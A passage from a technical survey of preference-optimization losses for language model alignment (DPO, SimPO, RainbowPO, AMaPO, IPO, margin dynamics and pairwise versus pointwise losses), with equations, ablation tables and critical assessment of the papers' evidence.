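| Home advantage | Subtracts a target margin γ | ODPO, SimPO | Left out |
| Reference policy | Removes or replaces π_ref | CPO, ORPO, SimPO | Added, as a mixture |
| Contextual scaling | Multiplies βρ by a factor for each pair | MallowsPO, WPO | Added |
| Rejection sampling | Selects responses to imitate samples from the optimal policy | RSO | Left out |
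| SFT loss | Adds −λ log π_θ(y_w\|x) | SLiC, CPO, ORPO | Left out |

Sorting the methods this way showed that ORPO used length normalization before SimPO made it a main feature. ORPO compares the odds p/(1 − p) of the two responses, where p is the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the chosen response has the higher p, ORPO's pairwise term is at most −log σ(Δ/(1 − p_l)), where Δ is the difference in average log-probability per token and p_l is the rejected response's p. This bound is SimPO's loss without the target margin and with a β that varies by pair.

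### One objective with switches

RainbowPO also reinterprets SimPO's target margin. It imagines a reference policy that already separates every pair by the same amount per token, and mixes this policy with the SFT model. The loss before contextual scaling is

−log σ( βΔ_θ − αβΔ_ref − (1 − α)γ ),

where Δ_θ and Δ_ref are the per-token differences under the policy and the SFT model. Setting α to 1 gives length-normalized DPO, and setting it to 0 gives SimPO. *AlphaDPO* (2024) reaches SimPO by another route, replacing DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution and adding a constant margin.

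The imagined policy cannot exist for some datasets, for the same reason that no reward function can give every pair IPO's constant gap. RainbowPO's experiments use one pair per prompt, which avoids this problem.

Contextual scaling comes from MallowsPO, which multiplies the score by a factor φ(x) that is larger when the two responses are predictable under the reference model. The factor works like a separate β for each pair.

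Zhao and colleagues call the components "mathematically orthogonal", but length normalization also changes the optimum. Dividing by two different lengths stops β log Z(x) from cancelling. The normalized loss instead treats the reward as (β/|y|) times the log-ratio plus a constant c(x), where |y| is the number of tokens. If Bradley-Terry holds, the optimal policy is

π_ref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x))/β ).

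At β = 10, a response whose reward is 1 above c(x) becomes 22,000 times as likely if it has 100 tokens and 490 million times as likely if it has 200. Training never comes close to these values, but the formula shows that length normalization rewards quality per token and that its effect depends on β.

### The 2024 ablation

The experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a length-corrected win rate of 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2. For each UltraFeedback prompt, the model generated five responses, a reward model called ArmoRM scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. Training ran for three passes. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers against its own, and Llama-3-70B was a second judge.

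| Cumulative change | GPT-4 Turbo, length-corrected | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama-3-70B, length-corrected | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9% | 42.3% | 57.8% | 2,169 |
| + length normalization | 44.3% | 42.4% | 61.4% | 1,942 |
| + reference mixing | 47.5% | 45.9% | 61.9% | 1,890 |
| + adjusted warm-up | 48.5% | 45.9% | 63.4% | 1,919 |
| + contextual scaling | 51.7% | 47.9% | 63.9% | 1,878 |

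The final score is 9.8 points above DPO. Length normalization did not change the raw win rate, so its gain came from shorter answers that won about as often. With the second judge, the total improvement was smaller, at 6.2 points, or 1.7 without the length correction.

The same components had quite different effects in other settings. The next table shows the change in length-corrected win rate, in percentage points, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

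| Component | Added to DPO | Added after length normalization | Removed from RainbowPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalization | +2.4 | – | −6.0 |
| Reference mixing | −1.7 | +3.2 | −1.1 |
| Contextual scaling | −0.7 | +1.7 | −3.1 |
| Squared loss | −2.4 | – | – |
| Home advantage | −0.2 | −1.5 | – |
| Rejection sampling | +1.0 | −1.1 | – |
| SFT loss | – | −4.4 | – |

Adding components one at a time measures each one's effect given those already present. Three components can be added in six orders, and RainbowPO uses one of them. A greedy search that began with reference mixing would have discarded it. Zhao and colleagues concede that the components are not empirically independent, yet they conclude from removing each one that all three are necessary. The evidence for reference mixing is weak. Removing it lowered the score by 1.1 points with GPT-4 Turbo, about one standard error of the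 difference, and raised it by 0.7 with Llama-3-70B. Length normalization has the best support, since adding it first helped and removing it hurt most.

The findings that some components are redundant also apply only to the setup tested. Rejection sampling slightly improved plain DPO, but Zhao and colleagues dropped it because it did not combine well with length normalization. They found that win rates fell steadily as they raised DPO's home advantage, γ, but the table's −0.2 comes from a run with γ = 0.001, which can change a pair's gradient weight by at most 0.00025. That run also used half of DPO's β, and its raw win rate was 2.4 points lower, a drop that so small a margin cannot explain.

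### Tuning and chance

The first step of the ladder changes both length normalization and the learning rate. According to the text, adding length normalization prompted a new search over β only, with the learning rate fixed. But the listed learning rates are 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 10⁻⁶ for the length-normalized runs, and no reported DPO run used the higher rate. The increase in β from 0.01 to 10 is smaller than it looks, because dividing 10 by a length of 500 tokens gives 0.02. Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, found that DPO depends strongly on both β and the learning rate, and that good values do not transfer between training datasets.

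The warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises from zero, raises a larger doubt. RainbowPO changed it from a tenth of training to 150 steps, which added 1.1 points on the ladder and 1.8 to plain DPO, bringing DPO to 43.7%. With length normalization and contextual scaling but no reference mixing, the score was 45.9% with the old warm-up and 50.5% with the new one, a difference of 4.6 points that is larger than any step on the ladder. Yet at SimPO's batch size of 128, and with about 60,000 prompts, a tenth of training would be roughly 140 steps, almost the same as the new warm-up. If RainbowPO used a similar batch size, most of the 4.6 points must be variation between training runs, which the published standard errors of about 0.75 points do not include.

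Longer training widened RainbowPO's lead over SimPO. After one pass, RainbowPO scored 48.1% and SimPO 48.0%; after three, they scored 51.7% and 48.4%. DPO also improved with more passes, and Zhao and colleagues could not explain why RainbowPO gained so much more than SimPO. The ORPO baseline probably learned very little in one pass, since its score of 22.9% equals the untrained model's. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO outperforms ORPO when the constraint to the reference model has the right strength.

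Other ablations confirm that the effect of length normalization depends on the rest of the loss. In *SimPO* (2024), removing it hurt performance more than removing the target margin. In *AMoPO* (2025), a reference-free method for several objectives, removing it cut the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 58.5% to 40.5%. But when *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) added it to a loss that already weights tokens, scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard fell significantly. The paper attributes the drop to normalization effectively lowering β, so retuning β might have reversed part of it.

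Some components seem to work with several different losses. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) adds a gate that limits how far training lowers the probability of rejected responses, and tests it on DPO, IPO and two other variants. In all 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and gate, the gated version won between 52% and 69% of the direct comparisons.

The broadest test, reported in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), was less encouraging. It used 20 DPO variants to train models with 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds per variant. None beat DPO significantly, and no category of modification was consistently better. However, the threshold for significance was strict. If the reported spread of 2.3 points is the standard deviation between seeds, a variant would have had to lead by about 6 points to count as significant.

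Developers have nevertheless adopted length normalization. *Olmo 3* (2025) trains its open model family with length-normalized DPO, using β = 5. *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a loss with separate switches for a length-normalized pairwise term, a margin and a term that anchors absolute probabilities.

### The reference model as a per-example margin

Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, use fewer components and put the margin at the centre. Their general loss is

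−m( h_w(log π_θ(y_w|x)) − h_l(log π_θ(y_l|x)) − γ ) + Λ(log π_θ(y_w|x)).

The functions h_w and h_l transform the two log-probabilities, γ is the margin, m scores the result, and Λ is an optional regularizer. DPO and SimPO both use m = log σ and no regularizer:

| | h_w(a) | h_l(a) | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βa | βa | β log π_ref(y_w\|x) − β log π_ref(y_l\|x) |
| SimPO | βa/\|y_w\| | βa/\|y_l\| | a positive constant |

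The DPO row only regroups the terms of βρ, but the reference model now sets a target for each pair that the policy's own preference has to exceed. In the worked pair at β = 0.1, the policy gives both responses the same probability, so its score is 0. The target is the reference model's margin, 0.1 · log(0.02/0.04), or −0.069. Subtracting it from the policy's score gives 0.069, as before.

(In the paper's table of other methods, the entries for IPO, SLiC and CPO need a change of sign. As printed, training would drive IPO away from its target.)

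*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) uses the same interpretation to explain when the reference model can be dropped. On UltraFeedback, the reference margins were closer to zero and varied less when the model being trained had written the responses. RainbowPO was trained on such responses, which may be why it could cut the SFT model's weight to a quarter.

If s = h_w − h_l is the policy's score, the gradient weight is σ(γ − s). Deng and colleagues argue that DPO's margins put this weight on the wrong pairs. Suppose the reference model strongly favours the rejected response in one pair, with γ = −2, and training has raised s to −1. The weight has dropped to 0.27, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. In a second pair, which the reference model ranked correctly with γ = 2, s has fallen to 1. The policy still ranks this pair correctly, but its weight is 0.73. Deng and colleagues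 call this underfitting on the first pair and overfitting on the second. It is a fault only if the goal is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability. Under RLHF's objective, the goal is a change relative to the reference model, which is what DPO measures.

### AMaPO's adaptive margin

Adaptive margin-attached preference optimization (AMaPO) keeps SimPO's length-normalized score and computes a new margin for each pair at every step. Ideally, a pair would get a margin equal to its true reward gap while its score was below that gap, and zero afterwards. Nobody knows the true gap, so AMaPO substitutes the average score μ in the current batch, with standard deviation σ_s:

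γ = max( μ · (μ − s)/σ_s, 0 ).

It then replaces every positive γ with β · e^γ and treats the result as a constant when differentiating. The table assumes μ = σ_s = 1 and β = 3, the paper's setting for Llama-3-8B, and compares the weights with those of a fixed margin of 1.

| Policy's score s | AMaPO margin | AMaPO weight | Weight with fixed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 22.2 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 8.2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
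| 0.9 | 3.3 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The rule is close to a switch at the batch average. Pairs just below the average get nearly full weight even though the policy already ranks them correctly, which is the overfitting AMaPO was meant to prevent. When μ is negative, as it may be early in training, the formula also wrongly gives the positive margins to pairs with above-average scores.

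Deng and colleagues trained base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback prompts. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Llama-3, base | Llama-3, instruct | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 40.3% | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 44.7% | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| AlphaDPO | 21.7% | 46.6% | 17.2% | 34.2% |
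| AMaPO | 26.4% | 46.1% | 24.3% | 34.5% |

AMaPO leads in three of the four settings. Its raw win rates are within 1.1 points of SimPO's in all four, so its advantage again depends on the length correction. The paper describes thorough tuning of every baseline, but its four SimPO scores are identical to those that the f-PO experiments took from SimPO's own paper, so they are probably published numbers rather than new runs.

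On RM-Bench, a test of whether a model assigns higher probability to better answers, AMaPO's average accuracy was 0.6 to 1.7 points higher than SimPO's. On the hard items, where the better answer has the worse style, AMaPO's accuracy was between 16% and 25%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. AMaPO also scored below SimPO on the MATH benchmark in all four settings. Deng and colleagues suggest that a positive margin on correctly ranked pairs may help with mathematics.

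The component ablation gave opposite answers for the two Llama models:

| AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Llama-3, base | Llama-3, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Full AMaPO | 26.4% | 46.1% |
| Without normalization by σ_s | 24.8% | 44.2% |
| Without the exponential | 24.0% | 47.1% |
| Without either | 20.7% | 47.2% |
| Without the zero margin | 22.3% | 48.6% |

Every component helped the base model, but three of the four reduced versions beat the full method on the instruction-tuned model. Deng and colleagues defend the full method by citing its MT-Bench score of 7.2, compared with 6.7 to 7.0 for the reduced versions. Batch size mattered about as much as the components. Increasing it from 16 pairs to 64 lowered the base model's win rate from 27.9% to 22.1%, even though a larger batch should give a more accurate estimate of the average score.

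## Comparing losses by their gradient weights

AMaPO criticizes DPO for how much weight it gives each pair during training, and any loss can be compared in the same way. A loss changes a network only through its gradient, so two losses that give every response the same gradient weight at every step train the same policy, even if their formulas look different.

### One weight for each response

On a preference pair, gradient descent moves the network's parameters in the direction

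d_w · ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − d_l · ∇log π_θ(y_l|x).

The weight d_w measures how hard the loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up, and d_l how hard it pushes the rejected one's down. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive both from a loss of the form −m(h_w − h_l) − Λ, whose parts have the same roles as in AMaPO's general loss. By the chain rule,

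d_w = m′ · h_w′ + Λ′ and d_l = m′ · h_l′.

| Method | d_w | d_l |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen response | 1 | 0 |
| DPO | βσ(−βρ) | βσ(−βρ) |
| IPO, in GPO's scaling | 2β(1 − βρ) | 2β(1 − βρ) |
| SimPO | βσ(γ − βΔ)/\|y_w\| | βσ(γ − βΔ)/\|y_l\| |
| DPO with an added SFT term | βσ(−βρ) + λ | βσ(−βρ) |
| Policy gradient | A(x,y_w) | −A(x,y_l) |

Policy-gradient methods have no fixed pairs. They weight each sampled response by its own advantage A. The last row shows one response above the average and one below it.

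*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024), which introduced GRPO, has a similar table from a reinforcement learning perspective. It lists the "gradient coefficient" by which each method multiplies the gradient of a token's log-probability. The coefficient is always 1 for SFT. For fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers, it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. PPO uses the advantage, and GRPO uses the group-relative advantage plus β(π_ref/π_θ − 1), which comes from the KL penalty. The table's DPO coefficient omits the factor β, which matters when comparing it with SFT's 1. At β = 0.1, the coefficient should start at 0.05, but without β it starts at 0.5.

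The same table lists where the responses come from, because equal coefficients on different data give different gradients. Shao and colleagues tested this with a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on correct answers from the current policy clearly beat fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial model, although both methods use coefficients of 0 and 1. The difference appeared only late in training, once the current policy had diverged from the initial model.

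GRPO did better still, which Shao and colleagues attribute to its coefficients, which vary with the reward and can be negative. But GRPO also used a learned reward model, while the other methods only checked the final answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the coefficients. GRPO's coefficients can also vanish, because all the advantages are zero when every answer in a group earns the same reward. With eight answers per question and a 5% success rate, this happens in 66% of groups.

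Some methods change only one of the two weights. *GAW-PO* (2026) gives each token of the rejected response a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 recovers DPO. It lowers the weight of a token when it estimates that penalising the token would interfere with preferred behaviour. Unequal weights shift the scores of both responses together, as pointwise losses can.

The weights describe the push on each response, which can differ from the resulting movement. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two log-probabilities, one small step with learning rate η changes the chosen response's log-probability by about

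η · ( d_w · ‖g_w‖² − d_l · ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ ).

When the gradients overlap strongly, lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. DPO fixes the ratio d_w/d_l at 1, but Yuan and colleagues show that setting it to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ keeps the chosen response's probability from falling and the rejected response's from rising, to first order.

### How the weight changes with the margin

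For losses that depend only on the margin, both weights equal w(ρ) = −βℓ′(βρ). The table gives the value of w(ρ) at β = 0.1.

| Loss | ρ = 0 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| DPO with 5% label smoothing | 0.045 | 0.022 | −0.004 |
| Squared loss, in GPO's scaling | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

Label smoothing treats every recorded preference as if it had a small probability ε of being wrong. The loss becomes (1 − ε) · ℓ(βρ) + ε · ℓ(−βρ), which for the logistic ℓ is the f-PO loss with f(u) = −log u and smoothed labels. Its weight simplifies to

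β · ( σ(−βρ) − ε ),

so smoothing subtracts the same amount, βε, at every margin.

The weights are comparable mainly within a row, because each row's scale depends on how a paper writes the loss. With IPO's original form, every weight in the last row would be 100 times as large. In that row, a pair at a margin of 50 pushes the margin down four times as hard as a new pair pushes it up, so a few pairs that overshoot can dominate a batch.

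### From weights to an equation for the margin

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, turn the weight function into a prediction of how the margin changes during training. They imagine a prompt with only two possible responses and a policy with one logit for each, θ_w and θ_l. The log of the probability ratio is then θ_w − θ_l, and the reference model adds only a constant to the margin. Gradient descent with learning rate η raises θ_w at the rate η · w(ρ) and lowers θ_l at the same rate, so

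dρ/dt = 2η · w(ρ).

If time is measured in units of 1/(2η), the margin equation becomes dρ/dt = w(ρ), so training can settle only where the gradient weight is zero.

For DPO, the equation is dρ/dt = β/(1 + e^(βρ)). Substituting u = e^(βρ) gives

du/dt = β² · u/(1 + u),

and separating the variables and integrating gives

u + log u = β²t + C.

For large t, u is much larger than log u, so the margin grows like (1/β) · log(β²t). It has no upper limit, but each equal increase takes much longer than the last. At β = 0.1, a margin that starts at zero reaches 10 after 272 units of time, 50 after about 15,000 and 100 after about 2.2 million.

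For the squared loss in GPO's scaling, the equation is linear, dρ/dt = 2β(1 − βρ), and a margin that starts at zero follows

ρ(t) = (1/β) · ( 1 − e^(−2β²t) ).

At β = 0.1, it covers 99% of the distance to its target of 10 in 230 units of time. This agrees with GPO's argument, which is based on the tails of the losses, and also shows how long the change takes.

That time course depends on how the IPO loss is written. Xu and colleagues write it as (τρ − ½)² and obtain a convergence rate of 2τ². This form is a quarter of GPO's loss when β = 2τ. IPO's original form has a rate of 2 for any τ, so at τ = 0.1 it converges 100 times faster. Both forms converge to the same limit, 1/(2τ).

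Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty also gives a finite limit. Xu and colleagues derive

dρ/dt = η · ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) − βρ ),

which settles where βρ equals the reward difference, the same target as in the regression methods. A plain policy gradient would multiply the right-hand side by 2 · π_θ(y_w|x) · π_θ(y_l|x). This factor leaves the limit unchanged but slows the approach once either response becomes rare.

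### Label noise and the finite attractor

Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels is wrong. A mislabelled pair pushes the margin down with weight βσ(βρ), while a correct one pushes it up with weight βσ(−βρ). Averaging the two in proportion gives

dρ/dt = (1 − ε) · βσ(−βρ) − ε · βσ(βρ) = β · ( σ(−βρ) − ε ),

the same weight as label smoothing. It is zero at

ρ* = (1/β) · log( (1 − ε)/ε ).

The margin rises below ρ* and falls above it, so DPO now has a finite attractor. At β = 0.1, the attractor is at 29 for 5% noise, 22 for 10% and 14 for 20%. IPO already had a finite attractor, and noise moves it from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ) without changing the rate of convergence.

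Xu and colleagues call the change in DPO a phase transition. In static terms, it is the familiar log-odds optimum, since 5% label noise has the same effect as 95% of raters agreeing. The attractor moves in smoothly from infinity as noise increases from zero. With one wrong label in a million, it lies at a margin of 138, so a run that stopped at a margin of 50 would look much the same as one with perfect labels.

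The averaging step assumes that mislabelled pairs are indistinguishable from correct ones during training. If each pair appears with one fixed label and the network is large enough to memorize the labels, no pair gets gradients in opposing directions and the attractor disappears. Label smoothing does not depend on this assumption, because it trains on every pair with both labels.

### Repulsion, weighting and reference

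Xu and colleagues classify methods along three axes: whether the loss explicitly lowers the probability of particular responses (repulsion), the shape of w(ρ) (weighting), and the kind of reference model.

| Method | Repulsion | Weighting | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | only through normalization | – | – |
| DPO | targeted | sigmoid | frozen |
| IPO | targeted | linear | frozen |
| PPO with a KL penalty | targeted | linear | frozen |
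| SimPO | targeted | sigmoid | none |
| TPO-S | targeted | smoothed sigmoid | none |
| TPO-H | targeted | linear, then constant | none |

TPO-S and TPO-H are losses that Xu and colleagues designed with the theory.

For repulsion, they prove that SFT lowers the rejected response's probability at a rate proportional to the square of that probability, so the decline slows quickly, while DPO's rate is proportional to the probability itself. But the DPO result holds only while the probability stays above some fixed level, and the same kind of bound holds for SFT above any fixed level. At β = 1, with a reference model that gives both responses a probability of ½, the two losses are identical in this two-response setting because σ(ρ) equals π_θ(y_w|x). At β = 0.1, SFT initially lowers the rejected response's probability ten times as fast as DPO, and DPO becomes faster only when that probability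 has fallen to about 4%. The advantage of targeted repulsion must come mainly from having many possible responses, where SFT takes probability from all other text and DPO takes it from a specific response.

The experiment on repulsion is more convincing. Xu and colleagues multiplied the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor κ (they write γ), where κ = 0 removes the repulsion and κ = 1 gives DPO. They trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs was 66.5% at κ = 0 and 99.5% at κ = 0.25. On the easier school problems in GSM8K, accuracy was already 95% without repulsion.

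More repulsion did not always help. On 50 hard training examples, accuracy averaged 97% at κ = 0.5, 87% at κ = 0.75 and 89% at κ = 1, where it ranged from 82% to 98% between runs. Xu and colleagues explain the dip by the way pairs share parameters. If v_j is the gradient of pair j's margin, then under DPO that margin changes at the rate

(β/N) · Σ_i σ(−βρ_i) · ⟨v_j, v_i⟩,

so the N pairs influence one another, and those with low margins dominate the sum. Their updates can undo the progress of easier pairs. The theory has a larger κ speed up this concentration. However, the number of examples whose margin rose above 100 and then fell back was 47 at κ = 0.25, 9 at 0.5, 42 at 0.75 and 4 at 1. It does not increase with κ, and at κ = 0.25 on GSM8K, 44 such collapses went with perfect accuracy.

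On the third axis, the reference model only sets the starting point in the margin equation. DPO's gradient weight fades because ρ grows, just as SimPO's fades as Δ grows. Xu and colleagues instead attribute the weaker gradient to the policy drifting away from a frozen reference model. Replacing the reference model with the current policy resets ρ to zero and DPO's weight to β/2, which should restart learning. It did so in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained on its own mathematics answers. Best ranking accuracy rose from 50% with a frozen reference model to 68% with a refresh every 2,000 steps and 73% with one every 200, compared with 75% for SimPO. The drawback is that the policy is less constrained to stay close to the original model. In another comparison, SimPO drifted 82 times as far from its starting point as DPO.

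### Tests of the margin curves

Most of the tests trained Qwen3-8B on 500 MATH problems, updating only a small set of added parameters. With τ = 0.1, IPO should settle at a margin of 5, while DPO at β = 0.1 should keep climbing. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models:

| Model | DPO margin | IPO margin |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,540 | about 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 579 | 1.2 |
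| Qwen3-4B | 367 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 305 | 5.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 629 | 2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 204 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 504 | 7.2 |

They count five model families, although the DeepSeek model is a retrained Qwen. The contrast between large and small margins appears in every row and held across four random seeds. IPO reaches its target margin of 1/(2τ) less reliably. When Xu and colleagues varied τ from 0.01 to 0.2, the final margins missed the target by 33% on average, and at τ = 0.2 the margin was 4.9 instead of 2.5.

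The evidence for logarithmic growth is weaker than the evidence for growth without a visible limit. The DPO curve for Qwen3-8B fitted the predicted form with an R² of 0.85. But at a margin of 1,540, βρ is 154 and DPO's weight is about 10⁻⁶⁸. If a pair learned only from its own gradient, its margin would have stopped growing long before that. The growth must come from other pairs that share its parameters and from the optimizer, AdamW, which enlarges small gradients. A logarithm fitted better than a straight line in the runs with 4 and 16 responses per prompt but worse in the run with 8, and each run had only six measurements.

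The noise experiment tests the attractor more directly. Xu and colleagues flipped a fraction of the labels and recorded DPO's final margin. They compared it with the closed form after dividing β by 4.4, a factor they fitted to the run with clean labels.

| Flipped labels | Closed form, β = 0.1 | Closed form, fitted scale | Observed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | no limit | 1,041 |
| 5% | 29 | 130 | 114 |
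| 10% | 22 | 97 | 97 |
| 20% | 14 | 61 | 64 |

One fitted number reproduces three margins to within about 12%, which supports the logarithmic dependence on the noise level. For full-scale training, Xu and colleagues put the factor at about 1.9. With 10% noise, the closed form gives a margin of 42, close to the observed 44 on the full MATH data, 41 on GSM8K, and 46 on MBPP, a set of programming problems with only 374 training examples. With clean labels, the margins on these three datasets ranged from 160 to 465, so noise brought very different margins to nearly the same value.

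The fitted factor has no good explanation. Xu and colleagues define it as a change in the speed of learning, but such a change only multiplies w(ρ) by a positive number, which cannot move the point where w(ρ) is zero. They suggest that interactions between pairs shift the attractor, but they cannot predict by how much. Part of the shift could come from memorization, since a network that has learned which pairs are mislabelled can raise the margins of the others above the closed-form value. Chance also affects the size of the first drop. Four runs with clean labels ended at margins of 152, 348, 785 and 2,219, and the lowest is not far above the result for 5% noise.

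### Losses designed from their weights

If the weights determine how training unfolds, a designer can choose them first and then derive the loss from them. *Suan* does this for safety training, arguing that the form of the gradient matters more than the optimum because practical runs rarely converge. In its preferred setting, the pair weight is σ(−Δ − 1), where Δ is the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, computed without the reference model. Each response is also pulled back towards the reference model with weight β · (σ(log-ratio) − ½), whose size never exceeds β/2. At β = 0.1, the pair weight and this pull balance at Δ ≈ 2.5 if the reference model considers both responses equally likely and their log-ratios move symmetrically.

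In tests on eight model families, models trained with Suan resisted harmful prompts almost as well as those trained with DPO and refused fewer harmless ones. Models trained with IPO also refused few harmless prompts but became only slightly safer. The comparison favours Suan because its settings were chosen through ablation experiments, while the baselines used published defaults.

Xu and colleagues started from a list of five properties:

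- The weight is zero at some finite margin.
- Far from that margin, the push does not fade to nothing.
- Training returns to that margin after overshooting.
- The weight is bounded, so no pair dominates a batch.
- The push is stronger below the target than above it.

IPO has the first three properties, but its weight is unbounded. TPO-H adds the fourth by clipping IPO's linear weight at a fixed size on both sides of the target. This turns the squared loss into a Huber loss, which is quadratic near the target and linear further away. TPO-S is SimPO with 5% label smoothing. Its weight is proportional to σ(−z) − 0.05, which lies between −0.05 and 0.95, where z is SimPO's score. This gives TPO-S all five properties. SimPO's target margin γ does not create an attractor, because it shifts the weight along the axis but never makes it negative.

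The table gives the IFEval accuracy of three models trained on UltraFeedback, averaged over five seeds. IFEval is a benchmark of instructions that a program can check without a judge model. cDPO is DPO with label smoothing.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPO-S | 66.8% | 61.4% | 76.5% |
| TPO-H | 66.4% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| SimPO | 66.5% | 60.9% | 73.9% |
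| DPO | 65.1% | 60.6% | 71.9% |
| KTO | 64.2% | 60.4% | 72.2% |
| cDPO | 64.1% | 59.8% | 70.6% |
| IPO | 64.2% | 59.7% | 70.3% |
| ORPO | 52.6% | 51.2% | 49.5% |
| SFT | 63.1% | 59.8% | 70.3% |

TPO-S has the highest average on all three models, but its lead over SimPO is clear only on Ministral (p = 0.013). On Qwen the p-value is 0.047, which would not be significant after a correction for three comparisons, and on DeepSeek it is 0.36. Xu and colleagues claim only that the attractor is a usable operating point. Even the gain on Ministral may not come from smoothing alone, since the listed target margin is 1.0 for SimPO and 0.5 for TPO-S.

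The other rows are evidence against using the attractor as a guide to quality. IPO has a finite attractor, yet it scored below DPO on every model. Adding smoothing to DPO lowered the score on all three models, by 1.0 point on average, while TPO-S beat SimPO by 1.1. Xu and colleagues suggest that a frozen reference model already bounds the margins, so smoothing only removes useful gradient. This contradicts their own theorem, under which DPO's margin grows without limit even with a frozen reference model. The methods without a reference model also normalize by length, so the table cannot separate the effect of removing the reference model from the effect of length normalization.

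A sweep over smoothing levels, on the DeepSeek model, was meant to confirm the attractor's location:

| Smoothing ε | Closed form | Final margin | Best ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 | 1,605 | 52% |
| 0.03 | 35 | 1,264 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 29 | 832 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 455 | 49% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 341 | 51% |

The margins fall in the predicted order but are 21 to 36 times the closed form (the paper rounds this to 25 to 35), compared with factors of 4.4 and 1.9 in the noise experiments. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to the same fitted scale. A simpler explanation may be that the reported margins and the closed form are in different units. TPO-S's score is an average per token, so an attractor at 29 would require the chosen response's tokens to be, on average, some four trillion times as likely as the rejected one's. The final margins are far too large to be per-token averages.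 If they are totals over responses of a few hundred tokens, the margin at ε = 0.05 is only about 3 per token, and training stopped well short of the attractor. The sweep also doesn't show a contrast with ordinary SimPO, because Xu and colleagues give SimPO's margin only as above 500 and still growing, and three of the smoothed runs also ended above 500.

Accuracy hardly changed across the sweep, but every value was close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the sweep could not have detected a difference in quality. Xu and colleagues instead take the stable accuracy as a sign that any amount of smoothing is enough. On AIME competition problems, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only 0.13, and they accept that the margin alone does not predict how well a model performs.

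It was also less clear which methods were better under the usual training recipe, which includes supervised fine-tuning on dialogues before the preference stage. On DeepSeek, all seven methods had ranking accuracies between 49.0% and 49.6%. On Ministral, SimPO led with 51.2%, followed by TPO-H with 50.8% and TPO-S with 50.4%, while DPO and KTO had 48% and IPO and cDPO had 47%.

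## Pairwise against pointwise losses under one training protocol

The margin equation covers losses that push the scores of two responses equally hard in opposite directions, which pointwise losses don't have to do. To test whether this difference matters, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained four pairwise and four pointwise methods under one protocol. They conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise matters more than the choice of score, but only on some tasks and models.

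### Eight losses and their scores

Five of the methods score a response by its log-ratio (*a* in the table below). SimPO uses s = log p, where p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT) use the log-odds, o = log(p/(1 − p)).

| Method | Kind | Loss on a pair |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | −log σ(β(a_w − a_l)) |
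| IPO | pairwise | (a_w − a_l − 1/(2β))² |
| SimPO | pairwise | −log σ(β(s_w − s_l) − γ) |
| ORPO | pairwise | −log σ(β(o_w − o_l)) |
| NCA | pointwise | −log σ(βa_w) − ½ log σ(−βa_w) − ½ log σ(−βa_l) |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | −log σ(a_w − a_l) + (a_w − 1/(2β))² + (a_l + 1/(2β))² |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | −σ(βa_w) + σ(βa_l) |
| ASFT | pointwise | −log σ(βo_w) − log σ(−βo_l) |

The β in the IPO row is the original paper's τ, which is half of GPO's β.

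Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) raises the chosen response's log-ratio until β times that log-ratio reaches ln 2, but it never stops lowering the rejected response's log-ratio. Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO) combines a pairwise term with squared terms that move the two log-ratios toward opposite targets. At its best β for the 8-billion-parameter model, 0.0003, the targets are ±1,667, and the gradient from the squared terms is initially over 6,000 times as large as the gradient from the pairwise term. Anchored preference optimization (APO-Zero) has its largest gradient at a log-ratio of zero, and the gradient shrinks in both directions. ASFT amounts to two separate classification problems, with the chosen response as a positive example and the rejected one as a negative example.

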